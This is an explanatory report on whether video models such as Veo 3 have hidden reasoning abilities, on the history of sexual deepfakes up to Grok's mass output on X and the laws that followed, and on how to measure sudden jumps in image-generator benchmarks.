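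Later tests supported only part of the claim. Veo 3 did have abilities, mostly in simple image processing, that depended on finding the right prompt. But its advantage over Veo 2 came mainly from being a better model, and many of its apparent successes at reasoning depended on lenient scoring.

### Solving a maze by filming the answer

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3 zero-shot, meaning without training it on the tasks. For each test, they gave the model a written instruction and a picture to use as the first frame. The model then generated eight seconds of video at 24 frames per second, or about 192 frames.

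In the maze test, the researchers gave Veo 3 a picture of a maze with white paths, black walls, a red circle at the start and a green circle at the goal, and prompted it for a video of the red circle sliding along the white path to the green one. In a successful video, each frame shows the red circle a little further along, so the frames contain the steps of the solution as well as the result. The researchers call this "chain-of-frames" reasoning, after chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. A program tracked the red circle through every video and rejected any in which the circle crossed a wall or the goal changed.

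On 5×5 grids, Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes in at least one of ten attempts, a measure called pass@10, and Veo 2 solved 14%. If every maze were equally hard, these scores would correspond to success rates of about 14% and 1.5% per attempt, so Veo 3 would be about nine times as reliable as Veo 2 but would still fail on most attempts. If some mazes were easier than others, the average rates would be higher.

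Making a video helped with some mazes but not all. Google's image editor Nano Banana, which draws the whole path in one picture, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but failed completely on irregular ones. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on small mazes presented as text but fell behind on 9×9 grids.

The term "chain of frames" can also mislead readers about how the model works. Video diffusion models generally remove noise from the whole clip together, so the model need not settle the steps in the order viewers see them. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined partly denoised videos from four open-source models. Between one checkpoint and the next, a wrong answer became a correct one in less than 1% of cases. Between denoising steps 10 and 20, about a quarter of the videos changed from one wrong answer to another, and after step 20 the answer stayed the same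 in 91%. These models seem to settle on an answer early and then mostly add detail, but nobody outside Google can run the same check on Veo.

### What Veo 3 did well and badly

Wiedemer and colleagues generated 18,384 videos. They made 744 of these for 62 qualitative tasks, with 12 attempts at each, and the other 17,640 for seven tasks that they measured more systematically.

Veo 3 did best at simple changes to a picture. It sharpened a blurred photograph and removed several kinds of noise in all 12 attempts at each, although diffusion models are trained to remove noise. It did worse on tasks with several steps. It popped numbered bubbles in the right order once in 12 attempts, and it got a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese twice.

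Veo 3 scored 0.77 out of 1 on edge detection (tracing the outlines in a photograph), counting the best of its ten attempts. A specialist model scored 0.90. Part of the gap arose because Veo 3 lost points for correctly outlining leaves and tyre treads that the human annotators had left out. But the specialist was still better, so anyone who needed edge detection lost little by not knowing that Veo 3 could do it.

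In another test, the model had to line up all the animals in a picture, and a program counted them. Veo 3 got up to 93% right within ten attempts, while Veo 2 did about as well as guessing. The 93% is less impressive than it looks because each picture had one to nine animals, so ten random guesses would include the right number 69% of the time.

In the visual analogy tests, Veo 3 had to apply the change shown in one pair of objects to another object. It could copy a change of colour or size, but on reflections and rotations it scored below the one in three expected from guessing. It tended to use the wrong axis, and taking the majority answer from several attempts lowered its score.

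The best evidence of an elicitation gap comes from a symmetry test. The researchers showed Veo 3 a grid with a pattern on the left half and asked it to complete the mirror image, using ten different wordings. Depending on the wording, success on the first attempt ranged from 8% to 48% on recognisable shapes and from 4% to 68% on random patterns. The best prompt told the model to "instantly reflect this pattern" and leave the existing half alone. The worst prompt for random patterns, which sounds just as reasonable, asked for a smooth, realistic animation completing the pattern. A customer who tried only that prompt would probably have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

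The scoring magnified this difference because one wrong cell was enough to fail a grid. On random patterns, an average of 7 of the 160 cells were wrong with the best prompt and 21 with the worst, so about 96% and 87% of cells were right.

Other useful tricks would have been hard for an ordinary user to guess. Veo 3 separated objects from their background more accurately when prompted for a green background rather than a white one, possibly because its training videos included many green screens. It also tended to keep things moving after finishing a task, which could spoil the answer. Adding something harmless for it to animate, such as a spinning colour wheel, helped keep the rest of the picture still.

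Wiedemer and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, since a better prompt might always exist. They rely on the same distinction between competence and performance as the experiment with small blue circles. The argument is sound for untried prompts, but for several tasks they also reported the best frame from the best of ten attempts, which they could identify only because they had the correct answer. That score is closer to an upper bound for a user who doesn't know the answer.

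### Weaknesses in the design

The paper treats any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability. A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 46% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, and therefore of being credited with the ability. One success in 12 is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.2% to 38%. Several of the listed abilities rest on a single success, including colouring a black-and-white photograph and working out the rule behind a set of grids. The paper acknowledges that the grid example did not follow the prompt perfectly.

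The researchers, who work for the company that sells Veo, also judged the qualitative videos themselves, and their strictness could greatly change a result. In one task, a person had to get a walnut out of an aquarium. The person used a tool to retrieve it in 11 of the 12 videos, but in only one did the tool avoid passing through the glass. The paper reports both figures, which correspond to success rates of 92% and 8%.

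A third difficulty is that Google's service uses a language model to rewrite customers' prompts before the video model receives them. Wiedemer and colleagues think that the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles, which Veo 3 completed in 8 of 12 attempts. They also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the pictures from the maze, symmetry and robot-navigation tasks and found that it could not reliably solve them alone. The rewriter is therefore unlikely to have solved those three tasks by itself, though it may have helped. They report no such check for most of the other tasks.

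When the researchers say Veo 3 was not trained for these tasks, they mean that nobody set the tasks as explicit training goals. They don't describe the training videos, which could have included animated maze solutions or photo-editing tutorials. If so, Veo 3 would still have had abilities its customers didn't know about, but those abilities would be less surprising.

### Stricter tests of the same claim

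In November 2025, *Thinking with Video* extended the idea to Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. It tested Sora 2 on visual puzzles and on written problems that the model had to answer inside a video, and concluded that video generation could become a general way for AI systems to reason.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) objected in *VIPER* that evaluations of this kind often use only one frame of a video, usually the last one or the one closest to the correct answer. They took 50 problems from *Thinking with Video* and two other benchmarks, choosing ones where the steps mattered. Veo 3.1 (the successor to Veo 3) solved 66% and Sora 2 solved 70% when judged by the last frame, but 30% and 24% when judged by the whole video. More than half of the apparent successes reached the right ending by an invalid route, such as a wrong path through a maze. That share would probably be lower for problems where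 the route matters less.

This objection applies to any task where the researchers scored only the best or last frame, but not to Veo 3's 78% score on mazes, because a program checked the whole path.

On the full VIPER benchmark of 309 problems, Sora 2 solved 23% and Veo 3.1 solved 20% in one attempt. With eight attempts, these figures rose to 59% and 43%. Veo 3.1's score fell from 28% to 15% when the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, received two frames per second of video instead of one frame every two seconds.

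*ViGoR-Bench* (Han, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) reported even lower scores. Veo 3 reached the correct final state in 8.4% of cases and Sora 2 Pro in 10.1%, although both scored about 85 out of 100 for visual quality. Han and colleagues call this contrast an "Illusion of Reasoning". Nano Banana Pro, an image generator, reached the correct result in 46% of cases, so the low scores were mostly due to the video models' limitations rather than impossible tasks.

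The scores probably understate what the video models could do, because they are based on the final frame, and Veo tends to go on animating after it has solved a problem, which can spoil a correct answer. In two-thirds of Veo 3's final frames, the background no longer matched the original picture. A single-frame score can also be too high if the final frame is right but the steps leading to it were wrong.

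*How Far Are Video Models from True Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, April 2026) found that even leading models succeeded less than 25% of the time on tasks that required logic. The models almost never succeeded on interactive tasks, such as playing a teacher who responds to a pupil's answers.

The August 2026 benchmark by He and colleagues is in some respects the fairest of these tests. It uses realistic pictures, because video models often do worse on line drawings, and its 27 tasks are short enough to finish in a normal clip. The main score multiplies progress towards the goal by how closely the video follows the rules. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 scored highest, with 51 out of 100, and Veo 3.1 scored 32. Under a strict standard that required finishing the task without breaking any rules, Seedance 2.0 succeeded 14.0% of the time and Veo 3.1 5.3%. People succeeded 97.1% of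 the time, but they could mark the picture or explain their answer aloud instead of producing a flawless video.

| Test | What counts as success | Veo | Best video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 50 problems | Last frame correct | 66% (Veo 3.1) | 70% (Sora 2) |
| Li and colleagues, same problems | Whole video valid | 30% (Veo 3.1) | 30% (Veo 3.1) |
| Li and colleagues, full benchmark | Goal reached, no invalid frame sampled | 20% (Veo 3.1) | 23% (Sora 2) |
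| Han and colleagues | Final state correct | 8% (Veo 3) | 10% (Sora 2 Pro) |
| He and colleagues | Task finished, no rule broken | 5% (Veo 3.1) | 14% (Seedance 2.0) |

Only the first two rows use the same problems, so the falling numbers in the rest of the table don't show that models got worse. The last benchmark accepted a task only if at least one current model solved a sample problem and at least one failed, so its scores describe tasks near the limit of what the models could do, not visual tasks in general. All three groups used AI models as judges, which are far from perfect. The judge used by He and colleagues agreed with people on which of two videos was better 73% of the time.

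In a further experiment, He and colleagues rewrote the prompts to describe the solution as explicitly as possible, so that the models no longer had to work it out. Some models improved, especially commercial ones, but the gains were limited, and the models often still failed to show the full solution. Some movements are hard to put into words, so a better description might help. Still, if the models already had the ability and only needed the right prompt, giving them the answer should have made a larger difference.

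### What fine-tuning added

When prompting fails, further training may show whether a model was close to having an ability. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (VBVR, 2026) provides about a million training examples of video reasoning tasks, mostly in an abstract visual style. Its developers used them to fine-tune several existing models, including Wan 2.2, a video model from Alibaba that anyone can download.

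He and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned models on their own benchmark. Wan 2.2's overall score rose from about 22 to about 40, and its strict success rate rose from 2.3% to 11.0%, twice Veo 3.1's rate. To see whether the training transferred to new problems, they grouped the tasks by how closely their structure resembled that of the training tasks. The table gives each model's average score before and after fine-tuning.

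| Model | Similar to training | Partly similar | Not similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 15.3 → 55.8 | 17.8 → 34.9 | 29.2 → 35.4 |
| Wan 2.1 | 11.3 → 25.1 | 17.0 → 20.2 | 25.6 → 22.0 |
| LTX-2.3 | 15.0 → 24.1 | 18.2 → 23.6 | 15.5 → 19.2 |

Fine-tuning transferred well from abstract drawings to realistic pictures when the task was similar, but much less well to different tasks. Wan 2.2 gained 40 points on similar tasks and 6 on dissimilar ones, while Wan 2.1 got slightly worse on dissimilar tasks. Wan 2.2 also lost 11 points on tasks that depend on tracking events over time. If fine-tuning had merely unlocked a general reasoning ability, the gains should have been more even.

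Some of the gain came from doing fewer things the prompt prohibited, rather than from better problem-solving. On a knot-untying task, Wan 2.2 succeeded about as often as before, but its score for obeying the rules rose from 0.02 to 0.34.

*VR-JEPA* (Ma, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) improved on this model by adding a separate network that predicts how the scene should change and guides the video generator accordingly. On a newer version of the VBVR benchmark, the success rate rose from 50.3% to 56.0%. Half of the benchmark's 100 tasks belong to families that appear in the training set, so a score near 50% doesn't mean the model can solve half of all new problems.

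Han and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-Edit, an image editor, on 10,000 computer-generated 8×8 mazes, first by showing it solutions and then by rewarding correct answers. Its success rate on mazes from 2×2 to 7×7 rose from 2% to 39% after the first stage and to 97% after the second. The benefits of this narrow training carried over to mazes smaller than the ones it trained on, but the test doesn't show whether they extend to other kinds of puzzle.

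### Hidden ability, a better model or generous scoring

The symmetry test is the strongest evidence that Veo 3 had hidden abilities, because rewording the prompt raised the success rate from 4% to 68% with the same model and grids. Together with the sharpening and outlining results, it shows that customers had been using a model with visual skills they would not have discovered from its advertised purpose or an ordinary prompt. These were mostly simple skills, however, and better specialist tools already existed for some of them.

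The improvement on mazes came mainly from a better model. Google announced Veo 2 in December 2024 and Veo 3 five months later. Both attempted the same mazes under the same rules, so lenient scoring can't explain the gap between them. Prompts may explain part of it, since the researchers compared different wordings on only one model and may have chosen ones that suited Veo 3. Even a better prompt probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because Veo 2 often made illegal moves almost as soon as the video began.

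Generous scoring matters most for the broader claim that video models can reason. Counting only valid solutions removed more than half of the successes in the 50-problem test, and a year after the Veo 3 study, the best model met the strict standard only 14% of the time. Better prompts may raise that figure, but models remained far from reliable on unfamiliar tasks even when the prompt described the solution or after fine-tuning on a million examples.

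Allowing several attempts is only mildly generous to the model, since users can also try again, but each attempt costs money. He and colleagues list Veo 3.1 at $0.20 per second of video. Ten eight-second attempts at one maze would cost $16, and the user would still have to check which, if any, was right.

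## Sexual deepfakes and the late arrival of rules

Veo 3's customers had overlooked some of its abilities, but the ability to make sexual deepfakes (sexual pictures or videos of real people made with software, usually without their consent) was public from the start, and the rules came late. The first examples appeared on Reddit in 2017. American platforms had no federal duty to remove such images on request until May 2026, almost eight and a half years after the first press report.

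By then Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had already posted millions of sexualised pictures in under two weeks. Since 2019, software had been able to turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Grok added a huge audience, effortless use and weak safeguards.

### From a Reddit forum to a button on X

In late 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Motherboard reported on them that December. The method typically needed hundreds of pictures of the target's face, a good graphics card, some technical confidence and hours of processing. Celebrities were the obvious targets because there was plenty of footage of them. Reddit banned the main forum in February 2018, but dedicated websites were already opening.

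Deeptrace (2019), a company that worked on detecting manipulated video, published the first well-known count of deepfakes. *The State of Deepfakes* reported 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 in December 2018, and classed 96% of them as pornographic. Videos on the four largest dedicated sites had more than 134 million views. According to Vice, 99% of the people shown in the pornographic videos were actresses and female musicians.

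Deeptrace also examined DeepNude, which Silicon Republic's *96pc of deepfakes online are pornographic in nature* describes as an app for "undressing" people in photographs. The app came out in June 2019 and worked only on pictures of women, and the full version cost $50. Its developer withdrew it within days, but copies kept circulating. The results were often crude, but a user now needed only one photograph and no skill.

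Open image models later improved the quality of sexual deepfakes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models fine-tuned to depict a particular person, mostly on the website Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 models the researchers examined closely, 96% depicted women, and some of the targets were Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers judged what a model was for by its name, tags and description and didn't generate any images, so the download count doesn't show how many sexual images people made.

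People who didn't want to run models themselves could use websites. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 "nudifier" services that process an uploaded photograph within minutes.

| Stage | Photographs of the target | Skill and cost | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit face swaps, 2017 | Often hundreds | Some technical skill, a gaming computer, hours of processing | One forum, then dedicated sites |
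| DeepNude, 2019 | One | No skill, $50 | On sale for days, then copies |
| Fine-tuned open models, from 2022 | As few as 20 | Some skill, about 15 minutes on a consumer computer | Almost 15 million downloads |
| Nudifier websites | One | No skill, often a fee | More than 200 services |
| Grok on X, December 2025 | One, often already on X | A short written request, free at first | 4.4 million pictures of all kinds posted in nine days |

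The targets changed too. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification requests on 4chan, found that about 75% concerned people who were not celebrities. This figure isn't directly comparable with Deeptrace's, which describes published videos, but the shift makes sense once a single photograph is enough to make a deepfake, because almost everyone has one online. Only 23% of the requests on 4chan got a response, whereas Grok replied automatically.

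### How many images Grok made

Grok's ability to do this was public months before the scandal. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 article in which the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would "remove her clothes" in public on X. Shortly before Christmas, Grok gained an "edit image" button that worked on any picture on the platform, according to an AFP report carried in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. On 31 December, Elon Musk, who controls X and Grok's developer xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

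In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The button and the publicity explain this fourteenfold increase better than a sudden improvement in the model does.

There are two main estimates of how many of these images were sexualised:

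- The Times analysed 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out those containing women, another judged whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The paper concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images it counted between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the result as 12,995 sexualised images, or 65%, which scales up to about 3 million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

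The two estimates are compatible because the CCDH included men and children and covered two more days. If its sample was random and its labels were right, the sampling error is about 1% for the total but larger for the images of children, with a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The CCDH's definition of a sexualised image matters more than the sampling error. It counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as in sexual positions. It did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, not of crimes or victims. But neither estimate includes pictures people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

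For comparison, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Because those were sexual videos, the comparison is of little use for judging the severity of each item, but it shows how much a large social network affects volume.

### What xAI changed

At the start of January, X put the responsibility on users, saying that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as those who uploaded it. On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying customers. According to Holyrood, X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying customers.

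Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app or website. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, says the company restricted the standalone service around that time, so the change may have come after the Times's checks or worked only partly. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters found Grok still producing sexualised images when users said the subject had not consented.

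Removing the existing pictures was slower. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample were still public in posts. Even after X removed a post, the picture remained available at its direct web address, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### Investigations without a verdict

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations in January 2026. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. By mid-October Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not reached even a provisional decision. It was still considering how X had assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X had responded to reports.

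Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service because Britain's Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. It instead negotiated with the company, now called SpaceXAI, which has since stopped people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with the service's image generator.

The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December. It falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for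 most of 2025.

Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of non-consensual AI images on the platform extends well beyond Grok, and that X blocked research into them by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch.

### Nine years of legislation

The table gives the date when each rule took effect and the delay since December 2017, when Motherboard published its first report.

| In force | Rule | Who must comply | Years since December 2017 |
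|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Virginia extends its intimate-image offence to fabricated pictures | People who share them | 1.6 |
| January 2020 | California lets victims sue | People who share them | 2.1 |
| August 2023 | EU Digital Services Act's risk duties | The largest platforms | 5.7 |
| January 2024 | Sharing offence in England and Wales includes deepfakes | People who share them | 6.1 |
| March 2025 | UK Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content | Platforms | 7.3 |
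| May 2025 | US Take It Down Act's criminal provisions | People who publish them or threaten to | 7.4 |
| February 2026 | Creation offence in England and Wales | People who make or request them | 8.2 |
| May 2026 | US Take It Down Act's removal duty | Platforms | 8.4 |
| December 2026 | EU ban under the AI Act | Providers and users of AI systems | 9.0 |

The rule gap therefore depends on which duty and which starting date one chooses. It was under two years for the first American state and 8.4 years for a federal duty on American platforms. The EU ban took 7.4 years counted from DeepNude in June 2019, but less than one year counted from Grok's edit button. The longer figure seems fairer, since the ban covers nudification apps in general, and these existed long before Grok.

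Under the Take It Down Act, publishing an intimate image of an adult without consent can bring two years in prison, and publishing one of a minor can bring three, according to Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now In Full Effect*. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known copies. National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $53,088 per violation. Newsroom America reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent warning letters to a dozen websites as soon as the removal requirement took effect.

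The Act would not have covered everything Grok posted. It applies only to AI images that show nudity or certain sexual content and that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. According to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026), an ordinary swimsuit photograph would probably not qualify, and many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis. The removal duty begins only after a victim has found and reported the picture.

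The EU ban applies earlier in the process, to the tools. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers must also build in adequate safeguards against such material, so the ban can cover general chatbots as well as dedicated apps. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

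One day is too short a test, but earlier evidence also suggests that a new law has little effect by itself. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes shut down within a week after losing a service provider. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined three other forums, using their ordinary pornography sections to estimate how much deepfake activity to expect without these events. Actual activity was at or above that estimate on all three. On one forum the rise began before the vote, and the study can't separate the effect of the law from that of the shutdown. The study period also ended in September 2025, eight months before the removal duty began, so the results show that the prospect of enforcement did not deter these users, but not whether enforcement itself would.

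### Labels and provenance marks

The EU's AI Act separately requires providers to mark synthetic media in a form that software can detect, such as a watermark or metadata, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. Most of these duties began in August 2026, with extra time for generators already on the market. Labels can help against political fakes or fraud, where the harm depends on someone believing the picture. They do much less for the victim of a sexual deepfake, because a woman whose colleagues see the image is humiliated whether or not they think it is real. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* notes that such images often already carry a watermark, an "AI-generated" label or a caption saying that they don't show the real person. A mark could still help investigators trace the tool that made the picture, if the person who shared it hasn't removed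 the mark.

### Was the technology too fast, or the harm neglected?

The view that lawmakers could not keep up is partly right, because several rules dealt with the previous stage of the technology. Britain's 2024 offence covered sharing sexual deepfakes but not creating them, although websites were already selling creation as a service. The Online Safety Act, which became law in 2023, left Ofcom unable to investigate part of what Grok did. Hurried laws can also do harm. Minnesota has passed its own ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both the apps and Grok's role but argues that the law is unconstitutionally broad.

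Neglect explains the timing better than the speed of the technology does. If speed had been the main obstacle, lawmakers should have done best in the early years, when the basic ability was public and changing more slowly. Virginia acted within 19 months, so early action was possible. But Congress let two bills on intimate images fail, the SHIELD Act in 2023 and the DEFIANCE Act in 2024, years after Deeptrace had published its count. The EU agreed on its ban and began applying it within a year of the Grok scandal, when image models were improving much faster than in 2019. The FCC took about a year to deal with cloned voices in robocalls, though it could use an existing law.

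The Grok case is even stronger evidence. The ability was old, 404 Media had reported its use on X seven months earlier, and X already had to assess such risks under both British and EU rules. Britain had outlawed realistic sexual fakes of children ("pseudo-photographs") in 1994, so its law already covered those images. xAI could also restrict Grok because it ran the model on its own computers, whereas Stability AI could not recall Stable Diffusion. xAI introduced its main restrictions, which were imperfect, within about two weeks of the surge. Vergnolle concludes that Europe may need to enforce its existing rules more than it needs new ones. That seems right for X, although the older rules gave regulators much less power over small nudification websites that aren't social platforms.

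The problem was neglected, but earlier laws would not necessarily have prevented most of the harm. People can fine-tune a model at home without any platform's permission, and the forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied carried on regardless. Earlier enforcement would probably have made the most difference at large companies such as X, which have staff, revenue and a product they can change quickly.

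## How large the jumps were, measured against earlier progress

Whether a release counts as a jump depends on how fast earlier systems had been improving. A 20-point gain is routine on a test where scores were already rising 20 points a year. On GenEval, a standard test of image generators, the 2024 and 2025 releases that people re-scored were within about three months of the trend. The gaps were larger on a harder test and in public votes, ranging from several months to 25 years, but the 25-year figure is based on an earlier trend that was too short and too flat to be reliable.

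### Converting a jump into years

AI Impacts, the group that defined hardware overhang, also searched the history of technology for sudden progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts each jump into years of progress at the earlier rate:

jump in years = (new result − result expected from the trend) ÷ the trend's yearly gain

Suppose a score was 50 a year ago and had been rising 8 points a year. At that rate, it would be 58 today. A release that scores 78 is 20 points above the trend, which equals 2.5 years of progress at the earlier rate (20 ÷ 8).

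The method counts only progress beyond what the earlier trend predicted, so if a field produces nothing for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once, the jump is zero. It also requires at least two earlier results, because a rate can't be calculated from one. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least 100 years "large". It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear and the new result plainly departed from it.

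The size of a jump can depend heavily on which earlier trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, a giant Victorian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the size of warships at the time had followed a curve that kept getting steeper, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend for short messages, and nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in energy released per weight of explosive. The researchers mostly picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these counts overstate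 how common jumps are in technology generally.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump equal to ten years of earlier progress. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. In image recognition, the obvious candidate for a large jump was AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet labelling contest in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of pictures, while no team in the previous two years had got below 25%. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts AlexNet only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, which was very short.

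Grace also explains how gradual progress can produce a sudden jump in a record. Aeroplanes became faster and could fly further every year after 1903, but none could set a transatlantic speed record until one had the range to make the crossing. When one first did so in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled. Lettering on signs in generated images has a similar threshold if a word counts only when all of it is correct.

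A ten-year jump is a demanding standard for a field this young. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, so such a jump today would have to be more than twice as large as all the progress since then.

### GenEval, 2022 to 2025

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tested image generators on 553 short prompts, such as requests for three of the same object or two objects in different colours. Software checked the pictures and gave no credit for partly correct ones. It agreed with human judges 83% of the time, nearly as often as the judges agreed with one another (88%).

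The software's scores have since become unreliable. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people re-score pictures from eight models. Google's Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) got 75.4 out of 100 from the software and 93.1 from people. One reason for such gaps is that the software's object detector was trained on an older collection of photographs and can miss a correct dining table drawn in an unfamiliar way. *EPIC* (2026) found a similar problem when testing its own image-generation method. Of 227 pictures the software had failed, GPT-5.5 rated 190 as correct.

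The human scores are therefore the better series. They begin with Stable Diffusion 2.1 (December 2022) at 42.5 and Stable Diffusion XL (July 2023) at 56.6. The table compares each later record with the average rate of progress up to the record before it. The last column shows how far ahead a perfect score of 100 would have been.

| Model | Released | Score | Expected | Months ahead of trend | Months ahead at 100 |
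|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | June 2024 | 75.2 | 78.8 | −1.8 | 10.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | October 2024 | 77.0 | 82.5 | −3.0 | 9.6 |
| BAGEL | May 2025 | 87.7 | 88.0 | −0.2 | 7.7 |
| Nano Banana | August 2025 | 93.1 | 92.4 | +0.5 | 4.9 |

The score rose 45.2 points in the 29 months from December 2022 to May 2025, or 18.7 points a year. Three more months at that rate would have brought it to 92.4. Nano Banana scored 0.7 points higher, which equals about two weeks of progress at the earlier rate (0.7 ÷ 18.7 = 0.04 years).

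That figure is well within the margin of error. Each model made one picture per prompt, so chance alone could shift the difference between Nano Banana and BAGEL by about 3.5 points, or a little over two months. The choice of judge matters more. By the software's scores, Nano Banana is six months behind the trend instead of two weeks ahead.

Kamath and colleagues also left out some important models, including GPT-4o, which came out two months before BAGEL. But even a perfect score would have put GPT-4o less than ten months ahead.

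On this test, better prompting raised scores more than any of these releases did. When Kamath and colleagues used longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, the score of FLUX.1-dev, an open model from August 2024, rose from 73.1 to 95.3. This elicitation gap of 22 points equals about 14 months of progress at the rate of the time. *RAISE* (2026) reached 94 on the software-scored version of the test by repeatedly revising its attempts, without further training of the image model.

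### A harder test and a public vote

By late 2025 the best models were close to the maximum score on GenEval, so later progress has to be measured another way. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 prompts that are especially hard for current models. One is for a picture of 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. Under the strict score, a picture counts only if it meets every requirement.

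Preference rankings measure something else. On LM Arena, visitors to a website choose the better of two pictures, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. If one model's rating is D points above another's, its expected share of the votes between them is

share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 80 points therefore means winning 61% of the time, and a lead of 240 means winning 80%.

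| Model | Released | GenOlympiad, strict score | LM Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 (GPT-4o's generator) | March 2025 | 5.2 | – |
| Nano Banana | August 2025 | 5.5 | 1155 |
| Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | 23.9 | 1235 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | December 2025 | 6.0 | 1264 |
| Nano Banana 2 | February 2026 | 12.4 | 1280 |
| GPT-Image-2 | April 2026 | 10.2 | about 1520 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | September 2026 | 14.9 | – |

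The 2025 ratings come from WaveSpeed's *LM Arena Text-to-Image Rankings 2026*, a vendor's copy of the table. Nano Banana 2's rating comes from *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. Duke University's *A new top banana* (2026) reports that GPT-Image-2 led by more than 240 points, the largest gap in the ranking's history. The figure of 1520 is Nano Banana 2's rating plus that lead, assuming Nano Banana 2 was still the runner-up.

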